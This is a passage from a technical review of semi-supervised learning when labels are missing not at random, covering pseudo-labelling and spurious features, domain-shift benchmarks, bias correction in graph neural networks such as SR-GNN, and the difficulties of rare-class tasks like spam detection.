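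*Towards Semi-supervised Learning with Non-random Missing Labels* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) later examined why FixMatch doesn't recover by tracking how a network revises its pseudo-labels. The network gradually corrected many early mistakes when the labelled data was balanced, but when it was skewed, error rates for the rare classes stayed high even after many rounds, and the network gradually stopped changing pseudo-labels from one rare class to another. FixMatch also made systematic mistakes, such as labelling many cars as trucks, the class most similar to them.

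Duan and colleagues' method counts how often predictions switch from each class to each other class. If predictions have often switched from "truck" to "car", the method raises the probability of "car" the next time the network predicts "truck". It also favours classes that have received few pseudo-labels. This keeps the network from ruling out alternative classes, and the method beat CADR by up to 15.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

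These experiments deal with class imbalance. Hu and colleagues chose images at random within each class, so the labelled dogs, for example, were typical dogs. Their results don't show whether the same corrections work when the labelled examples of a class share a misleading feature.

### A wrong rule can pass the threshold

The "calendar" example shows how pseudo-labelling can fail in that case. Of the 52.5 labelled messages with the word, 50 were spam, so a filter that uses only this word gives such messages a spam probability of 95.2%, just above FixMatch's threshold.

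The provider now runs the filter on the remaining mail. The analysts have already labelled every spam message with the word, so the roughly 4,950 messages that the filter marks as spam are all legitimate. The 950 other spam messages don't contain the word, so the filter marks them all as legitimate. Retraining on these pseudo-labels raises the filter's spam probability for messages with the word from 95.2% to more than 99.9%, even though the analysts haven't labelled any more messages.

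Overall, about 94% of these pseudo-labels are correct, because most mail is legitimate and most messages don't contain "calendar". A stricter threshold might have stopped the first round, but only because 2.5 legitimate messages happened to contain the word. Class-aware thresholds would not help. Because the filter predicts spam for only 5% of messages, they would lower the spam threshold and admit the same false alarms.

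### How self-training can discard a spurious feature

Unlabelled examples can also correct the bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, studied labelled sets in which a spurious feature predicts the class and unlabelled pools in which it does not. They proved that, under certain conditions, self-training reduces the weight on that feature almost to zero.

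Their classifier adds up a true signal and a spurious feature, each multiplied by a weight, to get a score. The sign of the score gives the class, and its distance from zero gives the confidence. Training on the pool minimises the average of

exp(−|score|)

which is small when predictions are confident. The overall size of the weights stays fixed, so the classifier can't lower this loss by scaling up every score. Chen and colleagues show that this procedure is equivalent to a form of pseudo-labelling that assigns new labels after every training step.

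In the pool, the spurious feature is unrelated to the class, so it only adds noise to the score. Suppose the true signal gives an example a score of 3, and the spurious feature adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability. Without the noise, the loss is exp(−3), or 0.05. With the noise, the score is 1 or 5, and the average loss is 0.19. The classifier can therefore reduce the loss by relying less on the spurious feature.

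The effect reverses when the true signal gives an example a score of 0. The loss is 1 without the noise and exp(−2), or about 0.14, with it. The spurious feature makes the prediction more confident, so training increases its weight. Whether self-training corrects or amplifies the bias depends on which kind of example has more influence on the average loss.

The theorem's conditions ensure that the first kind does:

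- **Separation.** The true signal separates the classes well, and its values are spread smoothly instead of forming isolated clusters.
- **A good start.** The classifier trained on the labelled set is already fairly accurate on the pool and doesn't rely too heavily on the spurious feature.
- **Independence.** In the pool, the spurious feature is unrelated to both the class and the true signal.

Without the smooth spread, high initial accuracy is not enough to stop the spurious feature's weight from growing. Chen and colleagues describe a pool in which the model already classifies most examples correctly with extreme confidence and is uncertain about a few. The loss on the confident examples stays almost zero however the spurious feature's weight changes, so the few uncertain examples determine the direction of the change, and the weight increases.

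They also tested neural networks on images. One labelled set contained celebrity photographs in which hair colour perfectly predicted gender, though it did not in the unlabelled pool. The other labelled sets contained handwritten digits, and each digit usually had its own colour.

| Labelled set | Accuracy on target data before | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, hair colour always matches gender | 81% | 88% |
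| Ten digits, colour matches in 95% of images | 82% | 91% |
| Ten digits, colour matches in 97% of images | 72% | 67% |

Most of the mistakes that self-training corrected on the faces were due to hair colour. On the digits, raising the correlation from 95% to 97% turned a gain of nine points into a loss of five. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to the lower initial accuracy of the network trained at 97%. The result is plausible given their theory, but it shows how hard the condition would be to use in practice. The provider would need to know its filter's accuracy on the target distribution, which it can't measure from the labelled set.

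The "calendar" filter fails the second condition badly. It relies entirely on the spurious feature and does no better than chance at finding spam in the provider's mail. The theorem also assumes two equally common classes, so it doesn't cover a pool in which 1% of messages are spam.

### Evidence from naturally different data

Chen and colleagues built their colour correlations artificially. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) provides a more realistic test. It adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets whose labelled and test data come from different places, times or groups, and compares ordinary training on the labelled set with several methods that also use unlabelled examples.

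Pseudo-Label and FixMatch update their pseudo-labels continuously. Noisy Student first trains a "teacher" network on the labelled set until it stops improving, then trains a "student" on the teacher's pseudo-labels, and repeats this only a few times. The last column of the table covers methods that use no pseudo-labels. They first train a network on the pool with a task that needs no class labels, such as predicting hidden words, and then fine-tune it on the labelled set. All scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

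| Task and measure | Labelled set only | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | Pretraining on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital (accuracy) | 82.0 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| Land use, later years (accuracy, worst region) | 34.8 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Animals, new cameras (F1) | 32.2 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| Toxic comments (accuracy, worst group) | 66.6 | 66.9 | – | – | 65.7 |
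| Product reviews (accuracy, 10th percentile of reviewers) | 54.2 | 52.3 | – | – | 53.9 |

Only the tumour and land-use tasks showed clear gains. On the three datasets not shown here, which cover poverty, wheat and molecules, ordinary training scored highest. The poor results don't seem to come from faulty code, because nearly all the methods beat ordinary training on a standard benchmark that tests transfer from photographs to sketches.

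The tumour results also show how a biased test can conceal a loss of accuracy. On new images from the hospitals that supplied the labels, Pseudo-Label was slightly more accurate than ordinary training (91.3% against 90.6%), but at the new hospital it was 14 points less accurate. The exact size of that loss is uncertain because results at the new hospital varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of 7 to 8 points for both methods.

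FixMatch and Noisy Student both use pseudo-labels and consistency between distorted images, so Sagawa and colleagues suggest that FixMatch may have done worse because it updates its pseudo-labels continuously. It starts assigning them while the network is still inaccurate. Pretraining avoids this problem because the network learns what tissue from the new hospital looks like before it is trained to identify cancer, but pretraining didn't help in every case.

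The source of the unlabelled pool also mattered. For tumours and land use, the pool came from the same hospital or period as the test data, but for animals it came from other cameras, and no method improved on ordinary training. When the researchers gave the network the true labels of the unlabelled images, the land-use score rose to 58.7 and the animal score to 44.0. Without those labels, the methods therefore missed much of what the network could have learned from the images. On the two text tasks, even true labels added only two or three points, so those tasks are a weaker test of the methods.

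The labels in these datasets cover certain hospitals, periods or cameras, whereas a labelled set chosen by keyword or user report covers certain kinds of cases. The researchers also tuned every method on labelled data from a separate distribution, such as another hospital. Many practitioners don't have such data, so unusually harsh conditions probably don't explain the disappointing results.

### Confidence in regions without labels

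Pseudo-labelling relies on the model's confidence, which is least trustworthy where almost no examples are labelled. Liu and colleagues measured this with 1,000 labelled and 59,000 unlabelled images of handwritten digits. The labels were missing at random given the features, but were scarce in regions where most images show a 0, 1 or 7. They compared each method's estimated error probability with its actual error rate on 10,000 test images.

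Self-training that assumed the labelled images were a random sample systematically underestimated its errors, and so did a classifier trained only on those images. The two gave similar results, so in this test the 59,000 unlabelled images neither caused the overconfidence nor reduced it. The same happened with pictures of clothing when labels were scarce for T-shirts and trousers.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to pseudo-label an image only if it looks more like the labelled images of some class than like the pool in general. The method treats every class as equally likely for all other images. With this change, the estimated error rates came close to the actual ones. The model still can't identify what the images in the unlabelled region show, but it gives uncertain predictions for them, which is useful to a doctor or a fraud team that can check such cases by hand.

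### Recent methods for unknown class proportions

Much of the newer work concerns unlabelled pools whose class proportions are unknown. In *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed how each training step changes the network's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities. They found that class imbalance in the labelled set passes into the pseudo-labels, and that repeated training can amplify it instead of averaging it out.

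Cheng and colleagues measured the accumulated bias by giving the network a plain black image. The image contains nothing to classify, so the predicted probabilities show which classes the network favours by default. During training with FixMatch, these probabilities moved towards the skewed class proportions of the training data. An earlier method, CDMAD, corrects for this bias by subtracting the scores for a blank image from those for each real image. Cheng and colleagues' method, DyTrim, goes further by dropping some of the easiest labelled examples in each round, mostly from the classes that the network favours.

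In one test, the largest class had 100 times as many labelled examples as the smallest, and the ratio in the unlabelled pool was 150. FixMatch reached an accuracy of 69.6%, averaged over the classes. Correcting the class bias raised this to 82.3% with CDMAD and 83.8% with DyTrim, the newest method. Like CADR, these methods correct a preference for certain classes. A network's output on a black image would not show whether it relies on hair colour or a suspicious word, because the image contains neither.

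Hou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Estimation*, studied the reverse case, in which the labelled set was balanced, with four images per class, and the unlabelled pool had arbitrary class proportions. They argue that standard methods wrongly assume a balanced pool, while newer ones try to estimate its proportions from too few labels. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a balanced pool and for one whose largest class was 150 times the size of its smallest.

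| Method | Balanced pool | Skewed pool |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 58.8% | 48.4% |
| SimPro, which estimates the proportions | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| SAGE, their method | 77.0% | 61.2% |

SimPro did little better than guessing among ten classes. SAGE avoids estimating class proportions and relies more on which images resemble each other. It also has two output layers. One learns from pseudo-labels and is discarded after training, while the other learns only from true labels and makes the final predictions. This keeps wrong pseudo-labels from training the final layer directly, but it would not protect that layer from a biased labelled set, a case Hou and colleagues did not test.

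With 40 balanced labels, FixMatch scored far lower in Hou and colleagues' test than the 88.6% reported in its original paper. Hou and colleagues used a smaller pool (11,650 images) and a quarter as many training steps. Comparing results across papers is therefore a poor way to judge how much harm biased labelling does, and comparisons within one paper are more reliable.

A pool may also contain examples from classes that nobody labelled. Yuan, Hou and colleagues (2026) note in *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* that standard classifiers often assign these examples to a known class with high confidence. If reviewers have never labelled a voice-message scam, pseudo-labelling can't create that category, and the filter may confidently classify the scam as a newsletter. Their method pulls uncertain examples towards a central point, away from all the known classes, and improved on earlier methods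 by at most 3.25%. The labelled set was balanced, as in Hou and colleagues' tests.

### What decides between correction and amplification

The unlabelled pool can correct a spurious regularity only if it contains examples that contradict it. A random sample of all mail would include plenty of legitimate messages with the word "calendar" and plenty of spam without it. But if the provider first collects messages by keyword and then labels a few of them, the unlabelled remainder has gone through the same filter, so a model can't learn from it how those words relate to spam in the rest of the mail.

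The features must also distinguish the classes. In the "report spam" example, all 1,000 messages have identical features, so the filter gives each of the 905 unlabelled ones a 53% probability of being spam. With a threshold of 95%, it accepts none of them and the bias does not change. Without a threshold, it labels all 905 as spam, which raises the share of spam in the training set to 95.5%, although the true share is 10%. The pool would look the same if it contained no spam, so no amount of such data could correct the filter.

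Even when the features distinguish the classes, unlabelled examples correct the bias only if the starting model is right about most of the examples that contradict it. In the digits experiment, the model met this condition when colour matched the digit in 95% of labelled images, but not when it matched in 97%. A few labelled counter-examples, such as spam without the word "calendar", may therefore help more than a large number of extra unlabelled examples.

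When the starting model is too weak for this, knowing how people chose the examples can sometimes make up for it. Liu and colleagues argue that unlabelled data can't help when labels are missing not at random, because the labelled and unlabelled examples then need not have anything in common. CADR's results show that it can help if an example's chance of being labelled depends only on its class. But people may not choose examples that way. If users tag mainly dogs photographed indoors, the labelled dogs don't represent all dogs, and a method that corrects only the class proportions may go on treating a sofa as evidence of a dog.

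## What happens when the labelled examples sit close together in a graph?

An investigator who has confirmed one spam account often checks the accounts it exchanges messages with next, and then their contacts. This finds spam efficiently because spammers tend to run groups of linked accounts. But the labels then all come from a few parts of the graph, and a graph neural network uses the links between accounts as well as their features.

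### How a graph network averages over neighbours

Suppose each account is a node and each link joins two accounts that have exchanged messages. The network stores a representation of every node, a list of numbers that starts out as the node's features. Each layer replaces this with a weighted average over the node and its neighbours. Zhu and colleagues write one layer as

H_k = σ(Ã × H_(k−1) × θ_k)

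The rows of H are the nodes' representations, Ã averages each node's representation with its neighbours', θ_k contains the learned weights, and σ is a simple non-linear function. Suppose 20% of an account's messages contain web links, compared with 90%, 90%, 80% and 70% for its four neighbours. A plain average over the five accounts is 70%, so after one layer the account looks like a heavy sender of links. After two layers, its representation also includes information from accounts two steps away.

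Averaging helps when neighbours tend to belong to the same class, because random differences between them cancel out. But it also preserves any other trait the neighbours share. In *Explaining and Adapting Graph Conditional Shift*, Zhu, Jiao and colleagues (2023) calculated both effects for a one-layer network on a simple random graph with two equally common classes. If nodes have D neighbours on average, averaging makes a general shift in the features √D times as large relative to the random noise. It multiplies the distance between the classes, relative to the same noise, by only √D × (s − d), where s is the share of links that join nodes of the same class and d is the share that join different classes.

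With 16 neighbours per node and 80% of links within a class, averaging makes the classes 2.4 times as far apart, but it makes a shift between the labelled nodes and the rest of the graph 4 times as large. For example, if the labelled accounts all belong to a community that writes unusually long messages, averaging makes that difference more pronounced.

### Labels reach only nearby nodes

In a two-layer network, a label can influence training only through nodes within two links of the labelled one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Normalize Then Propagate*, measured this coverage on Cora and Citeseer, two graphs in which nodes are research papers, links are citations and classes are research topics. The standard benchmark labels, which were not collected by following links, reached 61.4% of the nodes in Cora and 32.8% in Citeseer.

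Clustered labels usually reach fewer nodes. Suppose ten labelled accounts have ten contacts each. If they are scattered and share no contacts, they reach 100 other accounts in one step. If all ten are in contact with one another, each has only one contact outside the group, so they reach at most ten others.

A model's accuracy on a node depends on how close that node is to the labelled nodes, even when the labelled nodes are scattered. Han, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Label Position Bias in Graph Neural Networks*, measured closeness with personalised PageRank, which gives higher scores to nodes that a random walk visits more often. The walk starts at one node and follows links at random, with a fixed chance of jumping back to the start at every step. For each test node, the researchers added up its scores for all the labelled nodes.

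On Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, a graph of medical papers, test nodes with higher totals usually got more accurate predictions. The totals tracked accuracy more consistently than a node's number of neighbours or its distance from the nearest labelled node did. The pattern was strongest for label propagation, which ignores the features, and weaker when 60% of the nodes had labels. Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Topological Bias in Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern in graphs that mix several kinds of nodes, such as authors and papers.

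Han and colleagues responded by learning a new graph in which every node has the same total. This addresses the uneven coverage by evening out how much the labelled nodes influence each prediction, but it cannot correct the selection because it doesn't make the labelled nodes more representative.

### Imitating an investigation

To measure the damage from localised labels, Zhu and colleagues needed graphs in which they already knew every node's class, so that they could choose which labels to reveal. For each class, their sampler works as follows:

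1. Pick a random node of that class as a seed.
2. Find the 100 nodes with the highest personalised PageRank scores for that seed, using a 10% chance of jumping back at each step.
3. If the seed has 100 nodes with non-zero scores, reveal its label and the labels of those among the 100 that belong to the same class.
4. Repeat until the class has a preset number of labels.

For comparison, they trained networks on random samples of the same training nodes. In both cases, the test and validation nodes came from the standard benchmark splits.

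Step 3 makes the labels missing not at random. If 80 of a seed's 100 nearest nodes share its class, the sampler reveals the labels of those 80 and skips the other 20, so that part of the graph looks more uniform than it is. Zhu and colleagues' correction assumes covariate shift, which rules out this kind of selection. Violating that assumption may matter little here, since Zhu, Jiao and colleagues later judged that the relationship between representation and class changes only slightly in this test.

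### Measuring how far the labels have drifted

Zhu and colleagues created 100 biased labelled sets for each of the three citation graphs and trained a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard design, on each set. They then compared the representations of the labelled nodes with those of all nodes, using central moment discrepancy (CMD):

CMD = ‖E(Z_L) − E(Z_R)‖ / (b − a) + Σ ‖c_k(Z_L) − c_k(Z_R)‖ / (b − a)^k, for k = 2 to 5

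Z_L contains the labelled nodes' representations and Z_R contains those of the comparison nodes. E is the mean, and a and b are the lowest and highest possible values. The kth central moment, c_k, is the average of (Z − E(Z))^k, so c_2 is the variance. Higher moments describe the distribution's shape. Suppose a representation is a single number between 0 and 1. If the labelled nodes have a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.01, and the comparison nodes have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05, the first two terms are 0.2 and 0.04.

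On all three graphs, the network's F1 score fell as CMD rose. Perozzi and Zhu (2022), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks*, describe the correlation on PubMed as strong. CMD also rose sharply when Zhu and colleagues added layers to the network, as one would expect if each round of averaging amplifies the shift.

However, all 100 sets for each graph came from one sampler with a preset number of labels per class. The correlation shows that CMD can track this kind of bias, but not that a labelled set with a low CMD is safe. On both synthetic graphs and versions of PubMed, Zhu, Jiao and colleagues found that CMD tracked accuracy less closely than a measure that also compares the labelled nodes' classes with the target nodes' predicted classes.

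### A penalty and a set of weights

Zhu and colleagues propose two corrections. The first adds CMD to the training loss:

loss = average classification loss on labelled nodes + λ × CMD(Z_L, Z_R)

Here Z_R comes from a random sample of nodes, which need not be labelled. The penalty's strength, λ, was 1 in the main experiments. If the labelled accounts write unusually long messages, a representation based on message length will differ between labelled and random accounts, so the penalty discourages the network from using it.

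This works only if the network can adjust the representation. Some designs process each node's features first and then spread the results over the graph by a fixed formula. One of these, APPNP, uses personalised PageRank for the spreading, and training can't change that part. The second correction therefore uses kernel mean matching, a form of importance weighting. It chooses a weight β_i for each of the M labelled nodes to minimise

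‖ (1/M) Σ β_i ψ(h_i) − (1/M′) Σ ψ(h′_i) ‖²

The vector h_i contains a labelled node's PageRank scores, which describe its position in the graph, and h′_i contains the scores for one of M′ random nodes. The function ψ transforms these vectors so that matching their averages also matches other aspects of their distributions. Labelled nodes get low weights if they are in over-represented areas and high weights if they resemble the rest of the graph.

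Zhu and colleagues add two constraints. Each weight must lie between a lower limit of 0.2 and an upper limit, so that a few nodes can't dominate training. The weights within each class must also add up to the number of labelled nodes in that class.

The full method, SR-GNN (for "shift-robust"), applies both corrections to APPNP. The penalty acts on the processed features, and the weights multiply each labelled node's classification loss. The experiment favours the weights somewhat, because the sampler chose nodes by PageRank score and the weights correct for differences in the same kind of score. In practice, for example, investigators who follow payments or shared passwords may select accounts in ways that don't show up in the message graph.

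### How much accuracy came back?

The table gives micro-F1 for the citation graphs and accuracy for the two larger graphs, ogb-arxiv (169,343 papers in 40 classes) and Reddit (232,965 posts in 41 classes). The two measures are equal when each node has one class. The percentages after the larger graphs' names are the shares of nodes with labels. The last two columns show how much of the lost accuracy SR-GNN recovered, first relative to the biased GCN and then relative to the biased APPNP. In both columns, full recovery means matching the GCN trained on random labels.

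| Graph | GCN, random labels | GCN, biased | APPNP, biased | SR-GNN, biased | Recovered, from GCN | Recovered, from APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.8 | 67.6 | 71.3 | 73.5 | 45% | 23% |
| Citeseer | 70.3 | 62.7 | 63.4 | 67.1 | 58% | 54% |
| PubMed | 79.8 | 60.6 | 63.4 | 71.3 | 56% | 48% |
| ogb-arxiv, 1% | 66.0 | 59.3 | 59.8 | 61.6 | 34% | 29% |
| ogb-arxiv, 5% | 69.1 | 65.3 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 32% | 35% |
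| Reddit, 1% | 93.8 | 89.7 | 88.4 | 91.5 | 44% | 57% |
| Reddit, 5% | 94.0 | 90.9 | 88.9 | 92.1 | 39% | 63% |

Zhu and colleagues' headline claim, that SR-GNN removes at least 40% of the damage on the citation graphs, is based on a comparison with the GCN. But SR-GNN is APPNP with corrections added, so comparing it with APPNP is a better test of those corrections. On Cora, uncorrected APPNP scored 3.7 points higher than the GCN, and the corrections added only another 2.2. Scores on Cora also had standard deviations of 3 to 4 points, so the corrections may not help much with any particular labelled set.

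Even the APPNP column is imperfect, because it measures one design's recovery against the score that another design achieved with random labels. Two other tests avoid this by using the same network throughout. Adding the CMD penalty to the GCN recovered 15% of the loss on Cora, 26% on Citeseer and 33% on PubMed. Adding the weights to DGI, which learns its representations from the graph without labels, recovered 29%, 39% and 20%. Each test used only one correction, so one would expect smaller gains than with both.

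The corrections seemed to complement each other. On PubMed, APPNP scored 69.4 with the penalty alone, 66.4 with the weights alone and 71.3 with both. On Citeseer, the weights helped more than the penalty, and the scores in the same order were 63.9, 66.1 and 67.1.

The paper gives a drop of 14.6 points on PubMed for GAT, a network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. But GAT's score fell from 79.8 to 55.2, a drop of 24.6 points and the largest of any graph network on that dataset. Perozzi and Zhu also report a 30–40% improvement on classification tasks. This makes sense only as the share of the lost accuracy that SR-GNN recovered, since its score on PubMed was about 18% higher than the biased GCN's.

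Zhu, Jiao and colleagues report reproducing the performance loss from biased labels, but their replication is not independent because all four original researchers took part. Their scores for APPNP with biased labels also match the earlier ones exactly, including the standard deviations, so both sets probably come from the same runs.

Their comparison is more useful for judging other corrections. On Cora, two methods designed for graphs, EERM (68.3) and UDAGCN (36.2), scored lower than no correction (71.3). Their new method, GCONDA++, scored 73.0 on PubMed, 72.6 on Cora and 65.6 on Citeseer. They compared it with each half of SR-GNN separately but left out the full method, which had scored higher on Cora and Citeseer in the earlier paper.

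### When spam is half the labels and 1% of the graph

Zhu and colleagues motivate their work with spam and abuse, where they note that abusers typically make up less than 1% of cases. But their experiments use research papers and Reddit posts, with a preset number of labels for each class, so they don't show what happens when a class is far more common among the labels than in the graph.

Suppose spam makes up 50% of the labelled accounts and 1% of all accounts, and that the labelled accounts are otherwise typical of their class. This is pure class-prior shift. Let r be the share of spam accounts that a classifier flags and f the share of legitimate accounts that it flags. It then flags

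- 0.5r + 0.5f of the labelled accounts, and
- 0.01r + 0.99f of random accounts.

If the penalty made the two distributions of representations identical, any classifier based on them would flag the same share of both groups. Setting the two expressions equal gives r = f, so the classifier flags legitimate accounts at the same rate as spam. A perfect classifier would flag 50% of one group and 1% of the other, so the distributions of its representations can't be identical.

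Training balances the penalty against the classification loss, so the match won't be exact, but the penalty can still outweigh the benefit of separating the classes. Suppose the representation is a single number, 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate accounts. The means of the two groups differ by 0.49 and their variances by 0.24, and with the higher moments CMD comes to about 0.80. If the representation is the same for every account, CMD is zero and the best classification loss is that of a coin toss, about 0.69. With λ set to 1, the useless representation therefore has the lower total loss. A network might avoid the penalty by shrinking the gap between the classes and magnifying it again in the final layer, but this wouldn't remove the bias.

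The penalty could therefore make the model worse. Class-prior shift alone does not change how the accounts are ranked, but a network that merges the two classes to reduce CMD loses that ranking.

Kernel mean matching constrains the total weight of each class, so spam still has half the total weight after the correction. Reducing that share to 1% would require an average weight of 0.02 for spam accounts and 1.98 for legitimate ones. Even without the class constraint, the lower limit of 0.2 on each weight would keep spam at 10% or more of the total.

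Zhu, Jiao and colleagues provide evidence that matching can hurt performance on real data, although they didn't isolate class proportions as the cause. They trained networks on one database of research papers and tested them on another. The CMD penalty raised the score from 68.1 to 75.5 in a small version of the task but lowered it from 81.1 to 75.2 in a large one. On synthetic graphs, the penalty worked about as well as their own method when the relationship between representation and class changed little, but clearly worse when it changed a lot.

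An estimate of the true class proportions would help. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) compares several methods for obtaining one. On a version of Cora, averaging GAT's predicted probabilities gave class shares with a mean error of about 4.8 percentage points. Finding the mix of classes that best matched the predictions reduced the error to 2.5 points. An error of that size may be acceptable for a common research topic, but it is more than twice the prevalence of spam in the example.

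### Correcting a bias of unknown origin

SR-GNN needs a random sample of the nodes on which people will use the model. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Graph Neural Networks with Agnostic Label Selection Bias*, assume that no such sample is available. In their example, most of the labelled machine-learning researchers in a network of scientists collaborate with computer-vision researchers. A graph neural network may learn to treat such collaborations as a sign that someone is a machine-learning researcher, and misclassify machine-learning researchers who have other collaborators.

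To test this, the researchers favoured papers that cite or are cited by papers on other topics when choosing which to label. For each paper, or node, they calculated the share of neighbours from a different class. In the most biased condition, nodes whose share was at or above the average had a selection probability of 0.9, compared with 0.1 for other nodes. Every class had 20 labelled nodes, and the researchers excluded the test nodes from training.

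Their method looks for weights that make the features in the network's representation uncorrelated with one another. For each pair of features H_j and H_k, it chooses the labelled nodes' weights w to bring

mean(w × H_j × H_k) − mean(w × H_j) × mean(w × H_k)

close to zero. If "works with vision researchers" no longer correlates with the features that truly indicate the class, the network has less reason to rely on it. But Cora has only 140 labelled nodes in this test, and a representation of 32 numbers has 496 pairs. The weights can't remove every correlation, so the main version of the method gives priority to the features that matter most for classification.

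| Graph and network | Random labels | Biased labels | Biased labels, corrected | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 79.1 | 74.2 | 75.6 | 27% |
| Citeseer, GCN | 70.8 | 55.5 | 65.0 | 62% |
| PubMed, GCN | 78.5 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 49% |
| Cora, GAT | 81.0 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 22% |
| Citeseer, GAT | 72.2 | 64.8 | 66.3 | 20% |
| PubMed, GAT | 77.1 | 70.7 | 72.1 | 22% |

The method improved accuracy most for the GCN on Citeseer, but an uncorrected GAT was almost as accurate as the corrected GCN (64.8% against 65.0%). When applied to GAT, the method recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy on each graph.

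Fan and colleagues also tested an ordinary neural network that ignored the links. On Cora, it lost 2.1 points under the heaviest bias and the GCN lost 4.9. On Citeseer and PubMed, the two networks' losses were within a point of each other, so averaging over neighbours may not always make graph networks suffer more from biased labels. The theory of Zhu, Jiao and colleagues covers a simple kind of graph and a general shift in the features, so a selection rule based on neighbours' classes may have different effects.

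An earlier method, from *Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Learning with Nonignorable Nonresponses* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2019), handles labelling that depends on a node's own class, as when researchers prefer to label papers in fields they know. It estimates each node's probability of being labelled together with the classifier, then weights the labelled nodes by the inverse of that probability. To test it, Zhou, Li and colleagues merged Cora's classes into two, 818 papers on neural networks and 1,890 others, and made the chance of a label depend on the class. The method improved on a model that ignored the selection by up to 7.5%.

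The propensity-based correction did worse than no correction in Fan and colleagues' test, which fixed the number of labels per class and made selection depend on a node's neighbours. Under the heaviest bias, the GCN version scored 72.0% on Cora, 51.3% on Citeseer and 70.7% on PubMed, 2 to 4 points below the uncorrected GCN on each graph. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the method's reliance on accurate propensities, which are harder to estimate when part of the graph is hidden during training. But the method also scored lower when the labelled examples were chosen at random, by 3 points on Cora and 10 on Citeseer, so the correction can reduce accuracy even when there is no selection bias to remove.

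## What makes spam detection and other rare-class tasks so vulnerable?

The tests on citation graphs fixed the number of labels for each class in advance. A team that labels messages at random can't control how many of each class it gets. If 1% of messages are spam, 10,000 random labels yield about 100 spam messages. At 0.1%, they yield about 10. To collect 1,000 spam messages at that rate, reviewers would have to read a million messages, which would take more than 8,000 hours at 30 seconds each.

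Ten examples are too few to represent spam. A campaign that accounts for 5% of all spam has a 60% chance of not appearing among them. They are also too few for testing, because each one the filter misses lowers its measured recall by ten percentage points. Label quality can suffer too. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Google's search advertising, reports that raters struggle to stay focused and consistent when nearly everything they see is harmless.

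In *Challenges Of Applying Graph Neural Networks*, a set of slides about work at Google, Perozzi notes that random labelling may not be feasible when fewer than 1% of cases are positive. Teams therefore search for positives through focused sampling.

### What the search leaves out

The spam that a team finds comes mostly from campaigns it already knows about, and these examples are used to represent the whole class. Known cases can be concentrated in a few types, as with phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) collected such pages for 17 months and found that attackers imitated a few brands far more often than the rest. Many attackers also use ready-made phishing kits, so pages from the same kit can be near-copies. If a dataset builder splits these pages randomly between training and test data, a detector can score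 well by recognising copies. Dalton and colleagues therefore dropped test pages that closely resembled a training page.

The legitimate examples can be just as poor a guide, because almost all of them are easy if a team draws them at random. Suppose a provider handles a million messages, of which 1,000 are spam, and 1% of the legitimate mail, such as password resets and parcel notices, looks a lot like spam. That makes about 10,000 lookalikes, but a random sample of 1,000 legitimate messages would contain only about ten. A filter that blocks half of the lookalikes would stop about 5,000 legitimate messages while catching at most 1,000 spam messages.

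Teams that label what their own system finds suspicious have the opposite problem, a lack of labels for ordinary traffic. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a platform that detects attacks on language models and sends reviewers a selection of detections and near misses. A detector trained only on such cases would have the same gap as a bank that relies on alert feedback.

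*On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) studied language tasks that compare two texts, where up to 99.99% of possible pairs may be negative. Models trained on data chosen by heuristics to balance the classes did poorly on the full set of pairs. Labelling the pairs the model was least certain about worked much better. The same strategy failed in Silcock and Löwe's hate speech experiment, so its value depends on the task.

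Dalton and colleagues took their harmless pages from the browsing records of more than six million users and from search results for the brands that attackers imitate most. Including the search results was sensible because a detector that had seen a bank's name only on fake pages could learn to treat the name itself as a sign of phishing.

Spam that analysts miss stays in the pool. Suppose they find 300 of the provider's 1,000 spam messages, and the training program treats everything else as legitimate. Because spam is so rare, more than 99.9% of those "legitimate" labels are correct, and a random sample of 1,000 of them would contain less than one spam message on average. The harm comes from campaigns that analysts missed entirely. If 200 of the 700 missed messages share a template, that template appears in training only with the label "legitimate", and the filter learns to let it through.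 Choosing negatives from the pool that resemble known spam adds to the problem, because undiscovered spam is probably much more common among those messages.

### Precision depends on prevalence

Rarity also makes a filter's alerts less reliable, even if the filter has learned nothing false. With prevalence π, recall r and false-positive rate f (the share of legitimate messages that the filter flags),

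precision = π × r / (π × r + (1 − π) × f)

The table applies this to 100,000 messages and a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| Share that is spam | Spam messages | Spam caught | Legitimate messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |

To reach 90% precision at 0.1% prevalence with the same recall, the filter would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. Even that rate is far too high for rarer classes. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) describes a search for 10,000 documents in a rare language among 100 billion web pages. A classifier with a 0.01% false-positive rate would return 9,900 of them, along with 10 million wrong documents.

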